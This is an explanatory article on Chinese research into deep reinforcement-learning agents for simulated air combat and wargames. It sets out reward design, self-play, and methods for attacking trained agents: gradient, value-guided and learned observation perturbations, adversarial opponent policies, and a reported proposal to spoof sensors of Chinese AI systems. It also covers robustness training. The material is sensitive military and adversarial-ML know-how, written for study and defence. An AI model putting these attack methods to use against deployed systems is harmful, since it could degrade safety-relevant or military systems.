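# Chinese Research on the Robustness of Reinforcement-Learning Agents for Air Combat and Wargames

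## Air-combat and wargame agents and how they are trained

Researchers at Chinese universities and military academies train computer programs to fly simulated fighter aircraft and to command units in wargames, the rule-governed simulations of battle that armed forces use for study and training. Many of these programs learn by deep reinforcement learning (DRL), in which a neural network plays simulated engagements repeatedly and shifts towards behaviour that earned more reward. Their robustness is how well they keep performing when conditions differ from those in training, including when an adversary changes the conditions on purpose. The field is young. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, Pierron and Lahire (2026) found three Google Scholar entries from 2017 with both "reinforcement learning" and "air combat" in the title, and 48 from 2023. Their count is worldwide,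 but many of the 22 studies they compare come from Chinese groups.

### States, rewards and policies

In a simulated fight between two fighter aircraft, the agent is a program that controls one of them by repeatedly observing the situation and choosing an action. The state is the complete true situation at one instant, meaning where both aircraft are, how fast they fly and which missiles are in the air. The observation is the part of the state that the agent receives through its simulated sensors. After each action, the simulator advances the fight by one time step and returns a reward, a number that the designers assign to events such as a hit. An episode is one engagement from start to finish.

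The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Designers usually discount it: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts only γᵗ times its face value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The policy, written π, is the rule that maps each observation to an action, and in DRL that rule is a neural network. A value function estimates the return still to come. In its most common form it gives the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on:

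Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from state s with action a.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns the value function and picks the action with the highest value. After each step, it moves its estimate of the chosen action's value part of the way towards the sum of the reward received and the discounted value of the best next action. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and it caps how far one update can move the policy, which keeps training stable.

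The choice of rewards shapes an agent's behaviour. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomous Decision-making Method for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, trained an agent for one-on-one combat at long range with radar and missiles. The agent gains 50 points for shooting the opponent down, and loses 50 if its own aircraft goes down and 20 for a draw. If those were the only rewards, and leaving discounting aside, a fight with a win chance above 30% would have a higher expected reward than a certain draw. With a smaller penalty for a draw, the same training procedure would produce a more cautious policy.

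Lv and colleagues use a discount factor γ of 0.9, so a 50-point kill twenty steps ahead is worth only about 6 points now, and one fifty steps ahead about a quarter of a point. They therefore add smaller rewards along the way: 10 points for locking the radar on to the opponent, minus 10 when the opponent locks on to the agent, minus 5 for each missile launch, and running bonuses and penalties for speed, height, the angle from which the agent attacks its target, nearby missiles and elapsed time.

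### What an air-combat agent observes and controls

Within visual range, aircraft fight with cannon or missiles, and the outcome depends mostly on which aircraft can point at the other and which has more speed and height. Some agents directly control the aileron, rudder, elevator and throttle. Others split the task between a low-level network that learns to fly and a high-level network that issues orders, such as changing heading or firing a missile. Pierron and Lahire report that splitting the task stabilises training, while direct control is more realistic but harder to train.

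Beyond visual range, radar determines which aircraft can detect the other and when it can launch a missile, so the agent has to manage its sensors as well as its flight path. In the simulation of Lv and colleagues, each side flies the same F-16 model with two missiles, a search radar with a range of 120 km, a fire-control radar with a range of 65 km, and a warning receiver. The network receives the position, velocity and two relative angles of each aircraft, plus the relative positions of up to two incoming missiles. It first picks one of five tactical commands (search, lock, attack, evade or disengage), then sets the speed, roll, pitch and yaw for that command, along with settings for the radars or the missile launch.

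Lv and colleagues model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for an agent that has to act on incomplete information. In a plain Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the whole state. A POMDP consists of states, actions, observations, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, rewards, a rule that links states to observations, and a discount factor. Yet the paper's radar equations only set the distance at which a target becomes visible. They include no measurement error, and the agent's input lists the opponent's exact coordinates and velocity.

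Air-combat agents are commonly trained with exact information about their opponents. Of the 22 studies in Pierron and Lahire's comparison, 11 model no radar. Several of the best-known Chinese studies run on WUKONG, a closed simulator, and the early ones assume that the agent sees the opponent perfectly and use radar only for lock-on and missile guidance. Among the exceptions, Kong and colleagues' 2023 study of close-range team combat gave each aircraft a radar with a range of 20 nautical miles and a limited cone of view, and Bae and colleagues, in the same year, added noise that grows with distance. An agent trained only on exact data has had no chance to learn how to handle errors in it.

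### Scripted opponents and self-play

An agent also needs an opponent to train against. The simplest is a script, a program that follows fixed rules written by people. Scripts take little compute, are easy to read, and give an untrained agent something to beat. But the agent may learn to beat the script and little else.

In self-play, the agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents get harder as it improves, without anyone writing new scripts. An opponent that changes at every step makes learning unstable, so designers usually freeze the copy for a while before replacing it with a newer version. Many also keep a pool of older copies. *Autonomous Dogfight Decision-Making for Air Combat Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Song et al., 2025) combines PPO with a pool of past opponents and an automatic rule for choosing among them. *Dynamic and adaptive learning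 for autonomous decision making* (Wang, Ru et al., 2025) picks opponents whose difficulty matches the agent's current performance. Difficulty can also be raised through the starting positions instead of the opponents. *Maneuver Decision-Making Through Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Without Handcrafted Reward functions* (Zhang, 2023) widens the range of starting positions step by step from easy to hard and uses no hand-designed rewards.

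Lv and colleagues use both kinds of opponent. A rule-based expert system first generates pairs of situations and actions, which the network learns to copy for 200 rounds (behaviour cloning). The network then trains for 500 rounds with PPO in self-play against a periodically updated copy of itself. Every 50 rounds, training reuses stored experience to keep the policy from overfitting to one opponent. Experiments in this field vary enormously in scale. Lv and colleagues trained their agent on a laptop processor, while Pierron and Lahire report that Lockheed Martin's agent for an American dogfighting competition needed nearly a month on a large cloud server to learn its low-level manoeuvres.

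Lv and colleagues tested the agent against ten scripts they wrote, three aggressive, four balanced and three defensive, with 120 engagements against each. The agent won more than 70% of its engagements against six of them. Against a script that patrols at a distance and does not attack first, it won 63%, and a plain DQN agent did better. With 120 engagements, the margin of error on that 63% is roughly nine percentage points either way, so small differences between opponents could be due to chance.

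The test shows that the agent can cope with some variety in its opponents, but the paper's claim of robustness to extreme tactical styles seems too generous. The ten scripts come from the same rule framework that produced the training opponent, and none of them adapts to the agent or looks for its weak points, so the test does not show how the agent would perform against an opponent that studies it. The comparison with DQN is also hard to interpret, because the new agent differs from the baseline in its learning algorithm, its imitation phase and its self-play all at once.

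### What a wargame agent decides, and why it is hard

A wargame agent commands a force instead of a single aircraft. A typical computer wargame has a map, a scenario, a set of rules and two sides, red and blue, each with several units. At each decision point the agent tells its units where to move, what to shoot at, and which objective to seize or hold. *Intelligent Decision Making Technology and Challenge of Wargame* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares this task with the games in which AI had already beaten top human players. The paper was submitted in 2021, so its account of the state of the art is out of date, but the comparison still holds.

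| Feature | Go | Texas hold'em | StarCraft | Wargame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Long sequences of decisions | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Strategies that beat each other in a circle | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cooperation between units | no | no | yes | yes |
| Unbalanced sides | no | no | no | yes |
| Random combat results with high stakes | no | no | no | yes |

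A game of StarCraft or a wargame takes thousands of decisions, compared with about 150 in Go. Go players see the whole board, but in StarCraft and wargames each side sees only what its own units can see, so an agent has to infer what the other side is doing. Units also take different lengths of time to carry out their orders, which complicates teamwork because most methods for dividing credit among cooperating agents assume that they all act at the same time.

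Wargame scenarios are often unbalanced, whereas StarCraft's designers keep its three factions roughly equal in strength. In some of the scenarios that Yin and colleagues describe, red has the weaker force but better reconnaissance, while blue has more tanks. Ordinary self-play treats both players alike, so the weaker side may learn very little. In *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), a non-Chinese study of a small wargame on a hexagonal map, the agent soon won every game against a random player when it played one side of an unbalanced scenario, but never more than 35% when it played the other.

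The other difference is chance. In the wargames that Yin and colleagues discuss, each attack is resolved using a results table and corrections that depend on dice, so the same shot may destroy a squad, pin it down or do nothing. Lost units cannot be replaced, as they can in StarCraft, and among expert players losing them often means losing the game. The dice can therefore change the value of a position sharply, and the agent needs many more games to tell a good decision from a lucky one. Measuring whether an attack on the agent worked also takes more games for the same reason.

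The "circle" in the table is a case where strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A new version of an agent can then beat the previous one without being better overall. Self-play can go round in such a circle, and wargame developers have borrowed remedies from StarCraft. *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with its own software toolbox, describes separate red and blue agents that trained on about 200,000 games each. They used PPO and prioritised fictitious self-play, which chooses opponents from a pool of past versions and favours some over others. In the evaluation, they played the game's built-in agent and three professional-level programs by teams that had studied the game for years.

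Those rival programs relied on hand-written knowledge, which was the norm in 2021. Yin and colleagues wrote that most agents in Chinese wargame competitions encoded human players' experience as rules. They also described AlphaWar, a learning agent from their own institute that combined supervised learning with self-play, and reported that it had passed a Turing test against professional-level players in 2020. Passing meant that its play looked human, not that it beat those players. As late as February 2024, *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* noted that no AI agent had yet generally outperformed humans in wargaming.

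### Who does the work

The papers come from a fairly small set of institutions, judging by the listed affiliations. Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an is prominent in air combat. Zhang belongs to its Aeronautics Engineering College, and Lv and colleagues mostly work at the university, with one co-author at the University of Electronic Science and Technology in Chengdu. Researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University, also in Xi'an, wrote *Decision-making and confrontation in close-range air combat based on reinforcement learning* with a numbered unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and a national laboratory for aircraft design. The Beijing Institute of Technology's research site lists the paper by Wang and colleagues. In wargaming, the main institution is the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Yin and colleagues work, some of them also at the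 Academy's university. They credit other competition agents to the Information Engineering University and an officers' college of the People's Armed Police.

These groups overlap. Lv Maolong co-authored both the paper by Wang and colleagues and the dogfight paper by Chen and colleagues, and the 2026 simulation takes its environment and equipment parameters from his earlier work. Agreement between such papers is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the institutions worked independently. A talent programme for military science and technology helped to fund the 2026 study, so its publication in an open journal does not mean the work is civilian.

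The published research does not show what the Chinese armed forces actually use, and its robustness tests cover research agents in simulators, not systems in service. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, 張 (2026), a retired colonel writing in the Taiwanese navy's journal, claims that "Battle Skull", a system from the National University of Defense Technology, took part in the PLA's Joint Sword-2024 exercise. His source is an opinion column. He also attributes a program called AlphaWar to a private company, while Yin and colleagues attribute theirs to the Institute of Automation, so two products may share the name.

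### Two ways to attack a trained agent

Robustness tests usually start with a trained agent. The tester freezes the policy of this agent, called the victim agent, and then searches for its weaknesses in one of two ways.

One way to disrupt an agent is through an observation perturbation, which slightly changes the numbers that reach the network but not the true situation. For example, the opponent may appear a little further away, or its heading may be off by a few degrees. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the tester allows for each quantity. The state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) formalizes this setting with an adversary that alters only what the agent observes. Random noise of the same size is a much weaker test than a change chosen to do harm, so the two results should not be treated as equivalent. 張 urges Taiwan's navy to apply the idea by feeding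 false heat, acoustic and electromagnetic signals to Chinese AI systems.

The other way to attack an agent is through its opponent's behaviour. The victim's sensor data is accurate, but the opponent flies or manoeuvres in ways that lead the victim into mistakes. An opponent trained specifically to defeat one fixed victim is called an adversarial policy. It may lose to an ordinary script and still beat the victim, because the victim never met such behaviour in training. Exploitability measures the worst case, which is how much the best possible opponent would gain against a policy compared with equilibrium play. Robustness scores are more often based on the drop in return or win rate under attack.

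Tests also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker has the victim's network with all its weights, and can calculate how each input affects the chosen action and which small change would do the most damage. In a black-box test, the attacker sees only the victim's behaviour, or merely who won. White-box tests are good at finding weaknesses, and developers can always run them on their own agents. But a real enemy would rarely have the network, so a successful white-box attack does not by itself show that an outsider could do the same. Attacks that use an adversarial opponent depend less on such access, because the attacker can train the opponent's policy just by playing the victim many times and recording the results. The attacker still needs a copy of the victim, or a close imitation, to train against.

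## How small changes to an agent's observations are found

Even a tester who has the victim's network must search countless permitted changes to its input for the few that do real harm. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) introduced the SA-MDP, the standard formal model of this search, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They developed it on simulated robots and video games, and air-combat researchers have since adopted it.

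### The state-adversarial decision process

An SA-MDP is an MDP in which an adversary replaces the agent's observation of the true state s with a false one from a set B(s). The adversary is a function ν that picks one member of B(s) for each s. At each time step, the agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), and the simulator computes the next state from the true state s.

In most experiments B(s) is a box around the true state, so each observed quantity may rise or fall by up to ε, and all may change at once. Researchers usually rescale the quantities first, so that one ε can cover metres, degrees and metres per second. If a designer divides distances by 120 km and headings by 180 degrees, an ε of 0.05 allows errors of 6 km and 9 degrees. Comparing ε between two papers therefore means little unless both scale their inputs the same way.

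Observations can also be wrong in a POMDP, but those errors follow fixed probabilities, whereas the adversary in an SA-MDP always picks the worst permitted error.

If the policy and the adversary both stay fixed, they combine into one ordinary policy, and the agent's expected return from state s obeys

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | ν(s)) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and R is the reward. The false observation ν(s) enters in one place only, the choice of action. The reward and the next state depend on the true s.

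Now keep the policy fixed and let the adversary vary. The adversary then faces an ordinary MDP of its own: it observes the true state, its "action" is the choice of a false observation from B(s), and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Every MDP with finitely many states and choices has an optimal policy, so every fixed victim has a worst possible adversary. The victim's value against it, V*, satisfies

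V*(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) ]

This equation can be solved by starting with any guess for V* and repeatedly replacing it with the value of the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on a single answer. With γ = 0.9, fifty rounds cut the error to at most about half a percent of its starting size. The worst adversary can choose each change from the current state alone, without memory or randomness.

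The defender has no such guarantee, because an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues prove this with a three-state example. The best ordinary policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. An adversary that swaps the first two states, and reports the third as the first, makes this policy choose the wrong action in every state, so it gets no reward. A policy that picks actions at random still gets some reward, because it ignores its observations. A defender therefore sometimes has to accept a lower value in one state to get a higher value in another.

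Zhang and colleagues give an upper bound on how much value an agent can lose when its observations are altered. The loss is at most α times the largest total variation distance between the agent's action distributions for a true state and for any permitted false one, where α is 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest reward. Total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound is very loose. For γ = 0.9, the value that Lv and colleagues chose for their air-combat agent, α is 182 times the largest reward, but no attack can reduce the value by more than 20 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if the distance is below about 0.11, or below about 0.01 for γ = 0.99. In practice, the result serves as a hint. Testers look for observations that change the action distribution a lot, and trainers penalise agents whose distribution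 changes easily.

Nobody solves the equation for V* exactly for a realistic agent, because that would require finding a minimum over a box with dozens or hundreds of dimensions in every state. Practical attacks approximate this minimum. Each attack shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as the result it produces, so withstanding a weak attack is little evidence that an agent is robust.

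### Worst-case and random error

The two kinds of error can be far apart. For example, suppose a policy computes its action, such as a steering command, by multiplying each of eight observed features by 0.5 and adding the results. If ε is 0.1, the adversary can push all eight features by 0.1 in the same direction, which shifts the action by 8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4.

Random noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.1/√3, or about 0.058, for each feature. The weight halves this to 0.029. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined shift from eight features has a standard deviation of 0.029 × √8, or about 0.08. The worst-case shift is almost five times that. Noise would produce a shift at least half as large as the worst case only about once in 80 tries.

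The gap widens with the number of features, because the worst case grows in proportion to that number and the random error grows only with its square root. If all n features have equal weights, the worst case is √(3n) times the random error, or about 10 times for a robot with 34 sensor readings and about 34 times for one with 376. The ratio is much smaller if one feature dominates the decision.

The same ε can allow a strong attack or a mild one, depending on which norm limits the change. Some researchers limit the combined length of the change (the L₂ norm) instead of the change to each feature (the L∞ norm). With an L₂ limit of 0.1, the adversary in the example could shift the action by only 0.14.

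### Following the gradient

For a linear policy, the weights show the adversary which way to push each feature. For a neural network, the gradient plays this part. It is a list of slopes, one per input, and a tester with the network's weights can compute it in a single pass. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the oldest of these attacks, takes one step:

s* = s + ε · sign(∇ₛ J)

J measures how far the agent's action has moved from its original choice, for instance as a squared difference. The method uses only the sign of each slope because the box limits each input separately, so the adversary can change every input by the full ε. At the true observation the action has not moved, so a squared difference is at its minimum and all its slopes are zero. The tester therefore measures the slopes at a slightly randomised observation. On the eight-feature policy, a step of ε from the true observation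 in the directions found this way gives the exact worst case.

Because neural networks are not linear, the gradient at the true observation may be wrong at the edge of the box. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves the result back into the box if it leaves. It too starts from a slightly randomised observation.

Zhang and colleagues ran a ten-step PGD attack on DQN agents for Atari video games, changing each pixel by at most one grey level out of 255. Their Pong agent normally won by 21 points, the maximum, but lost by 21 under attack. Their agent for Freeway, a road-crossing game, fell from 34 points to zero.

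Many agents with continuous controls do not choose a single action. Their network outputs a bell curve over possible actions, and the agent draws from it. A plain PGD attack draws one action for the true observation and one for the false one, then increases the difference between them, so part of each gradient reflects the luck of the draw. Three Hong Kong-led papers from 2025 try to improve on such attacks. In the first, *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare the two curves as wholes. Their method, distribution-aware projected gradient descent (DAPGD), maximises the Bhattacharyya distance:

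J = −ln ∫ √( π(a | s*) π(a | s) ) da

The integral measures overlap. It equals 1 if the curves coincide, which makes the distance 0, and it approaches 0 as they separate.

Duan and colleagues tested DAPGD on a simulated racing car in Safety Gymnasium, a set of navigation benchmarks. The three tasks were reaching a goal, driving in a circle and pressing buttons. They set ε to 0.1 and averaged rewards over 1,000 episodes in three experiments. The agent's reward fell from 26.0 to 20.0 on the goal task, from 42.1 to 33.4 on the circle, and from 9.1 to 5.4 on the buttons. The paper reports an average reduction 18.67% greater than the best rival's. Most of that difference comes from the button task, where the reduction was 45% greater, compared with about 6% and 5% on the other two.

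The idea is also less new than the paper suggests. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues proposed the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which maximises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the gap between two whole distributions. If the width of the bell curve does not depend on the observation, as they assumed for PPO, the Bhattacharyya distance is exactly a quarter of the KL divergence, so the two gradients have the same signs and the attacks are identical. Duan and colleagues did not compare their attack with MAD, but they did compare it with a PGD variant that uses KL divergence, which was the strongest rival on all three tasks. They report that the Bhattacharyya distance beat KL in a separate comparison on the button task, so some difference may remain when the width varies.

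### Asking what the action costs

A large change in an agent's action may do little harm. For example, a robot may have several good ways around an obstacle, and making it switch from one to another achieves nothing. Value-guided attacks therefore look for the false observation ŝ in B(s) that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)), the value of the resulting action in the true situation s. The tester follows the gradient of Q step by step, as in PGD.

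The attack must score the agent's action in the true state s, using Q(s, π(ŝ)). An earlier version scored it in the false state, using Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), and Zhang and colleagues found that correcting this made the attack more successful. PPO poses a related problem because it learns only V(s), the value of being in a state, and not Q. An adversary that minimises V(ŝ) finds an observation that looks dangerous, but the agent may respond to it sensibly.

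The attack also depends on the quality of the value network that guides it, usually called the critic. A critic left over from training may be inaccurate, or its gradient may point in useless directions. Robust Sarsa, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, replaces this critic with a new Q-network. The tester lets the frozen victim play, records its states, actions and rewards, and trains the new network on them. A penalty keeps the network's output from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, so that its gradient gives a usable direction.

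They compared the attacks on PPO agents that control simulated walking robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, over 50 episodes each. The table gives the average return.

| Robot | ε | No attack | Random noise | Critic from training | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
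| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

A tester who tried only random noise would have passed all three robots. On Walker2d, the critic-based and MAD attacks also had little effect, but Robust Sarsa cut the return by four fifths. The ranking of the weaker attacks varies between robots, so no single one of them is a safe default.

The same experiments show how hard it is to train agents to resist these attacks. A Hopper agent that was attacked on half of its training steps, to get it used to false observations, had a return of 174 even when it was not under attack. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a penalty on how far the action distribution moves within B(s). Under the strongest attack, the penalised Humanoid agent kept a return of 6,074, compared with 884 for the ordinary one. The penalised Hopper agent also did better than the ordinary one but still lost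 about 60% of its return. Because PPO results vary a lot between training runs, the researchers trained at least 15 agents of each kind, and most of the penalised agents were more robust.

### Adversaries that learn

The worst adversary is the solution of an MDP, so a tester can search for it with reinforcement learning. The tester freezes the victim and treats it as part of the simulator. A second network observes the true state, outputs a change to the victim's observation within the budget, and receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Unlike a gradient attack, this adversary can learn to make a change that does no immediate harm but leads the victim to a worse state later.

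*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods of this type. ATLA trains the adversary and the agent in turns, so each has to adapt as the other improves. PA-AD splits the search between a "director", which chooses how the policy's output should change, and an "actor", which finds an observation that causes that change.

A learned adversary has a hard job if the observation is large, because it has to choose a change for every input at every step. The two other Hong Kong papers simplify it. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), led by a different Zhang from the SA-MDP paper, propose an attack called STAR in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The gradient still sets the direction of each change, and the adversary learns only where to spend the budget:

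change = ε · [ βM(s) + (1−β)(1−M(s)) ] · sign(∇ₛ J)

A small network outputs M(s), which marks each observed quantity as critical (1) or redundant (0). With β = 0.75, the critical quantities change by 75% of ε and the others by 25%. Although the paper uses the phrase "state-aware", the mask selects quantities within an observation, such as a joint angle, rather than moments in an episode. Other attacks perturb the victim only at time steps when its decision matters most.

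The victims were PPO controllers for two four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, in the RaiSim physics simulator. Each controller received 34 readings and controlled 12 joints. On Aliengo, with ε = 0.025, random noise lowered the reward by 1.5%, FGSM by 13%, the best iterated gradient attack by 28% and STAR by 34%. On ANYmal, with ε = 0.1, the reductions were about 1%, 17%, 31% and 37%, in the same order. The paper reports 45% for STAR on ANYmal, but that figure divides the reduction by Aliengo's baseline. The mask concentrated on the body's orientation and the front legs, in a rhythm that seems to follow the robot's stride.

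STAR's lead over the gradient attacks deserves some caution. Zhang and colleagues gave the iterated attacks 10 or 20 steps of size ε/N, where N is the number of steps. Such an attack can change an input by the full allowed amount, ε, only if every step moves that input in the same direction, so larger steps might have made these attacks stronger. The paper's theory does not help settle this, which leaves only the experiments as evidence for STAR. Its two conditions for a successful attack depend on a quantity that adds up, over all actions, the difference between the victim's action probabilities with and without the attack. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so as printed this quantity is always zero. The "necessary" condition then always holds, and the "sufficient" one holds only if the attack changes nothing.

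A companion paper, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, by Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), uses the same mask but adjusts β automatically. The attack, AGMR, compares the average slope of the critical inputs with that of the redundant ones and raises β when the critical slopes are larger. According to the paper, β approaches 1 when the critical inputs dominate, but the formula applies a sigmoid function to a ratio between 0 and 1. This keeps β between 0.5 and about 0.73, so AGMR never concentrates its budget as sharply as the paper's description suggests.

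Zhang and colleagues tested AGMR on the ANYmal robot with ε = 0.125. On flat ground, the reward fell from 0.975 to 0.967 with random noise, 0.777 with the best gradient attack and 0.623 with AGMR. The corresponding rewards were 0.920, 0.903, 0.769 and 0.698 on hills, and 0.881, 0.872, 0.588 and 0.486 among obstacles. But they ran only 10 episodes per setting, and the results varied widely. Among obstacles, AGMR's standard deviation of 0.572 was larger than its average reward, so its lead of 0.10 over the best gradient attack could easily be chance. Its advantage over random noise is clearer, since the robot fell in three or four episodes under AGMR and in none or one with noise.

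Both papers also trained the victims against their attacks, and afterwards the victims resisted the gradient attacks much better. Under STAR, the victims lost reward at first but recovered as training continued. A hardened network is still fixed, however, so a new adversary trained against it could find other weaknesses.

### Linking changes over time

STAR and AGMR choose each change from the current state alone. He et al., most of them at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, argue that an attack does more damage if each change fits the ones before it. Their adversary, AAT, is a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. It bases each change on the recent states, the victim's actions and its own earlier changes. It looks back over several windows at once, starting with one of five time steps and doubling the length each time, so that it can disturb the immediate decision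 while following a longer plan.

AAT learns from recordings of earlier attacks. For each recorded change δ, it estimates an advantage, A = Q(s, a, δ) − V(s, a), which measures how much more the change helped the attacker than a typical change would in the same situation. Large estimates are often errors, so the method replaces A with A/(1 + λ|A|), which keeps its size below 1/λ. During an attack, a separate network predicts the highest advantage possible in the current state, and the transformer generates a change intended to achieve it. This takes one pass through the network, about two milliseconds in the paper's tests, compared with four to ten for FGSM.

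The main results are averages over 10 runs of the Atari game Breakout. A PPO agent's score fell from 427 points to 41 under FGSM, 34 under the best earlier learned attack, and 7 under AAT. Against a DQN agent, AAT only tied with another attack, TSGE. The agent scored 6.6 under AAT and 6.4 under TSGE.

He and colleagues also ran black-box tests, in which the attacker trains a substitute agent, computes the changes on it, and applies them to the real victim. FGSM was considerably weaker in these tests, leaving the PPO agent with 130 points, but AAT still cut its score to 20. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's weights but must alter its input directly, which is simple in an emulator and much harder against a working sensor.

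Defences that stop simple attacks did not stop AAT. In Pong, a PPO agent trained with the SA-MDP penalty scored 20.2 without attack and 20.0 under FGSM, so a tester using only FGSM would have wrongly judged it almost immune. It scored −3.2 under AAT and −3.5 under AdvRL-GAN, another learned attack.

In a simulated football game, the player with the ball tended to lose control of it under gradient attacks and to pass to the opposing team under AAT. He and colleagues also attacked the observations of a single unit in a StarCraft battle with five units per side. They report that AAT lowered the whole team's reward and win rate more than rival attacks did.

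AAT's results depended heavily on the quality of the recordings it learned from. In the best case, it learned from 20,000 episodes in which FGSM had already cut the victim's score by more than 80%. It then reduced a DQN agent's score in the submarine game Seaquest from 2,385 to 360. With recordings of random attacks, it only reduced the score to 2,326. AAT therefore improves an attack that already works, but does not replace the search for one.

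In an SA-MDP, if the victim has no memory and the state is complete, the strongest adversary depends only on the current state. History can then help the adversary only by making a good approximation easier to learn. If the observation leaves something out, an adversary with a memory could have a real advantage. For example, one frame of a video game does not show which way the ball is moving, and a radar picture may not show where an opponent went after it left the screen. The experiments on AAT do not distinguish between these two explanations for why history helps. They used only games and simulated robots and, like the tests of DAPGD, STAR and AGMR, included no aircraft, so their percentages do not carry over to air combat.

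## Air-combat agents under observation error

In 2020, the year Zhang, Chen and colleagues published the SA-MDP, Kong, Zhou and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an published a version for air combat. *UAV Autonomous Aerial Combat Maneuver Strategy Generation with Observation Error* describes an agent trained to fly a simulated uncrewed fighter armed with a gun. The training includes a penalty that makes the agent's commands less sensitive to observation errors. The team objected that earlier learning agents for air combat all assumed exact information about the fight. The paper has 95 citations in Scopus.

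### The simulated dogfight

The simulator treats each aircraft as a point with a speed and a direction. Kong and colleagues ignore the torques that rotate an airframe, because they study the choice of manoeuvre and not flight control. Writing v for speed, θ for pitch, ψ for heading, φ for roll and g for gravity, the motion follows

dv/dt = g (n₁ − sin θ)

dθ/dt = (g/v)(n₂ cos φ − cos θ)

dψ/dt = g n₂ sin φ / (v cos θ)

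The agent controls the forward load factor n₁, the normal load factor n₂ and the roll angle φ. The forward load factor changes the aircraft's speed. The normal load factor, roughly the lift in multiples of the aircraft's weight, bends the flight path in a direction set by the roll angle. At 200 m/s, a level turn with a lift of five times the weight changes the heading by about 14 degrees a second. Each command takes effect with a short lag, as in a real aircraft.

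The agent observes 14 numbers, seven for each aircraft: three coordinates, speed, pitch, roll and yaw (heading). Kong and colleagues scale them first, dividing each coordinate and each speed by its range and each angle by 360 degrees.

The simulation includes no gunfire. The agent earns one point at each decision if it is flying within 30 degrees of the direction to the opponent and the opponent is flying within 60 degrees of that same direction, which puts the agent roughly behind it. The agent loses a point when the opponent holds that position. Whoever holds it for five decision periods in a row wins. The rule doesn't include distance, so in principle an aircraft could win from well outside gun range.

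An untrained agent rarely reaches such a position by luck, so Kong and colleagues added a second reward. They collected 500 fights by hand and applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. This reward penalises distance, difference in speed and the two angles, and the angles together weigh about 13 times as much as the other two terms. Training did not converge without it.

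The opponent is a search program. It scores all 49 combinations of seven standard manoeuvres for itself and seven for the agent, then picks its move assuming the agent will make its best reply. During training it searched four levels ahead. It also flew a weaker aircraft, with 80% of the agent's thrust and a slower roll, because equal aircraft tended to end up chasing each other's tails.

### The robustness penalty, term by term

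The training method builds on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which uses two networks. The actor turns an observation into one exact set of commands, and the critic estimates the value Q of those commands. Plain DDPG adjusts the actor to raise Q. The state-adversarial version, SA-DDPG, adjusts it to raise

(1/N) Σᵢ Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) − κL, where L = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖ u(sᵢ) − l(sᵢ) ‖₂

Here the sᵢ are N recorded situations, 1,024 per update. For each one, u and l are upper and lower limits on the three commands that the actor could issue if every observed number were wrong by up to ε. The double bars denote the length of u − l, so L is the average width of the range of possible commands. The constant κ sets how heavily that width is penalized.

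Interval bound propagation computes u and l. It starts with the box of permitted observations and works through the network layer by layer, calculating a centre and a radius for each unit. For example, if a unit adds half of one input and subtracts half of another, and each input may be off by 0.1, its output may be off by up to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. In general, the method multiplies the incoming radii by the absolute values of the weights and adds the results. It ignores the fact that errors in different units often come from the same input and partly cancel, so the final range contains every possible output but is usually wider than necessary.

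The justification for the penalty comes from a bound in the SA-MDP paper, which limits the loss of value by how far the agent's action distribution can move. DDPG outputs a single exact action, so any two different actions, however close, count as distributions with no overlap, and the distance between them is always at its maximum. Kong and colleagues use the standard remedy of assuming a little Gaussian noise around each action. When the gap between two actions is small, the distance between their distributions is then roughly proportional to it, and the penalty keeps that gap small.

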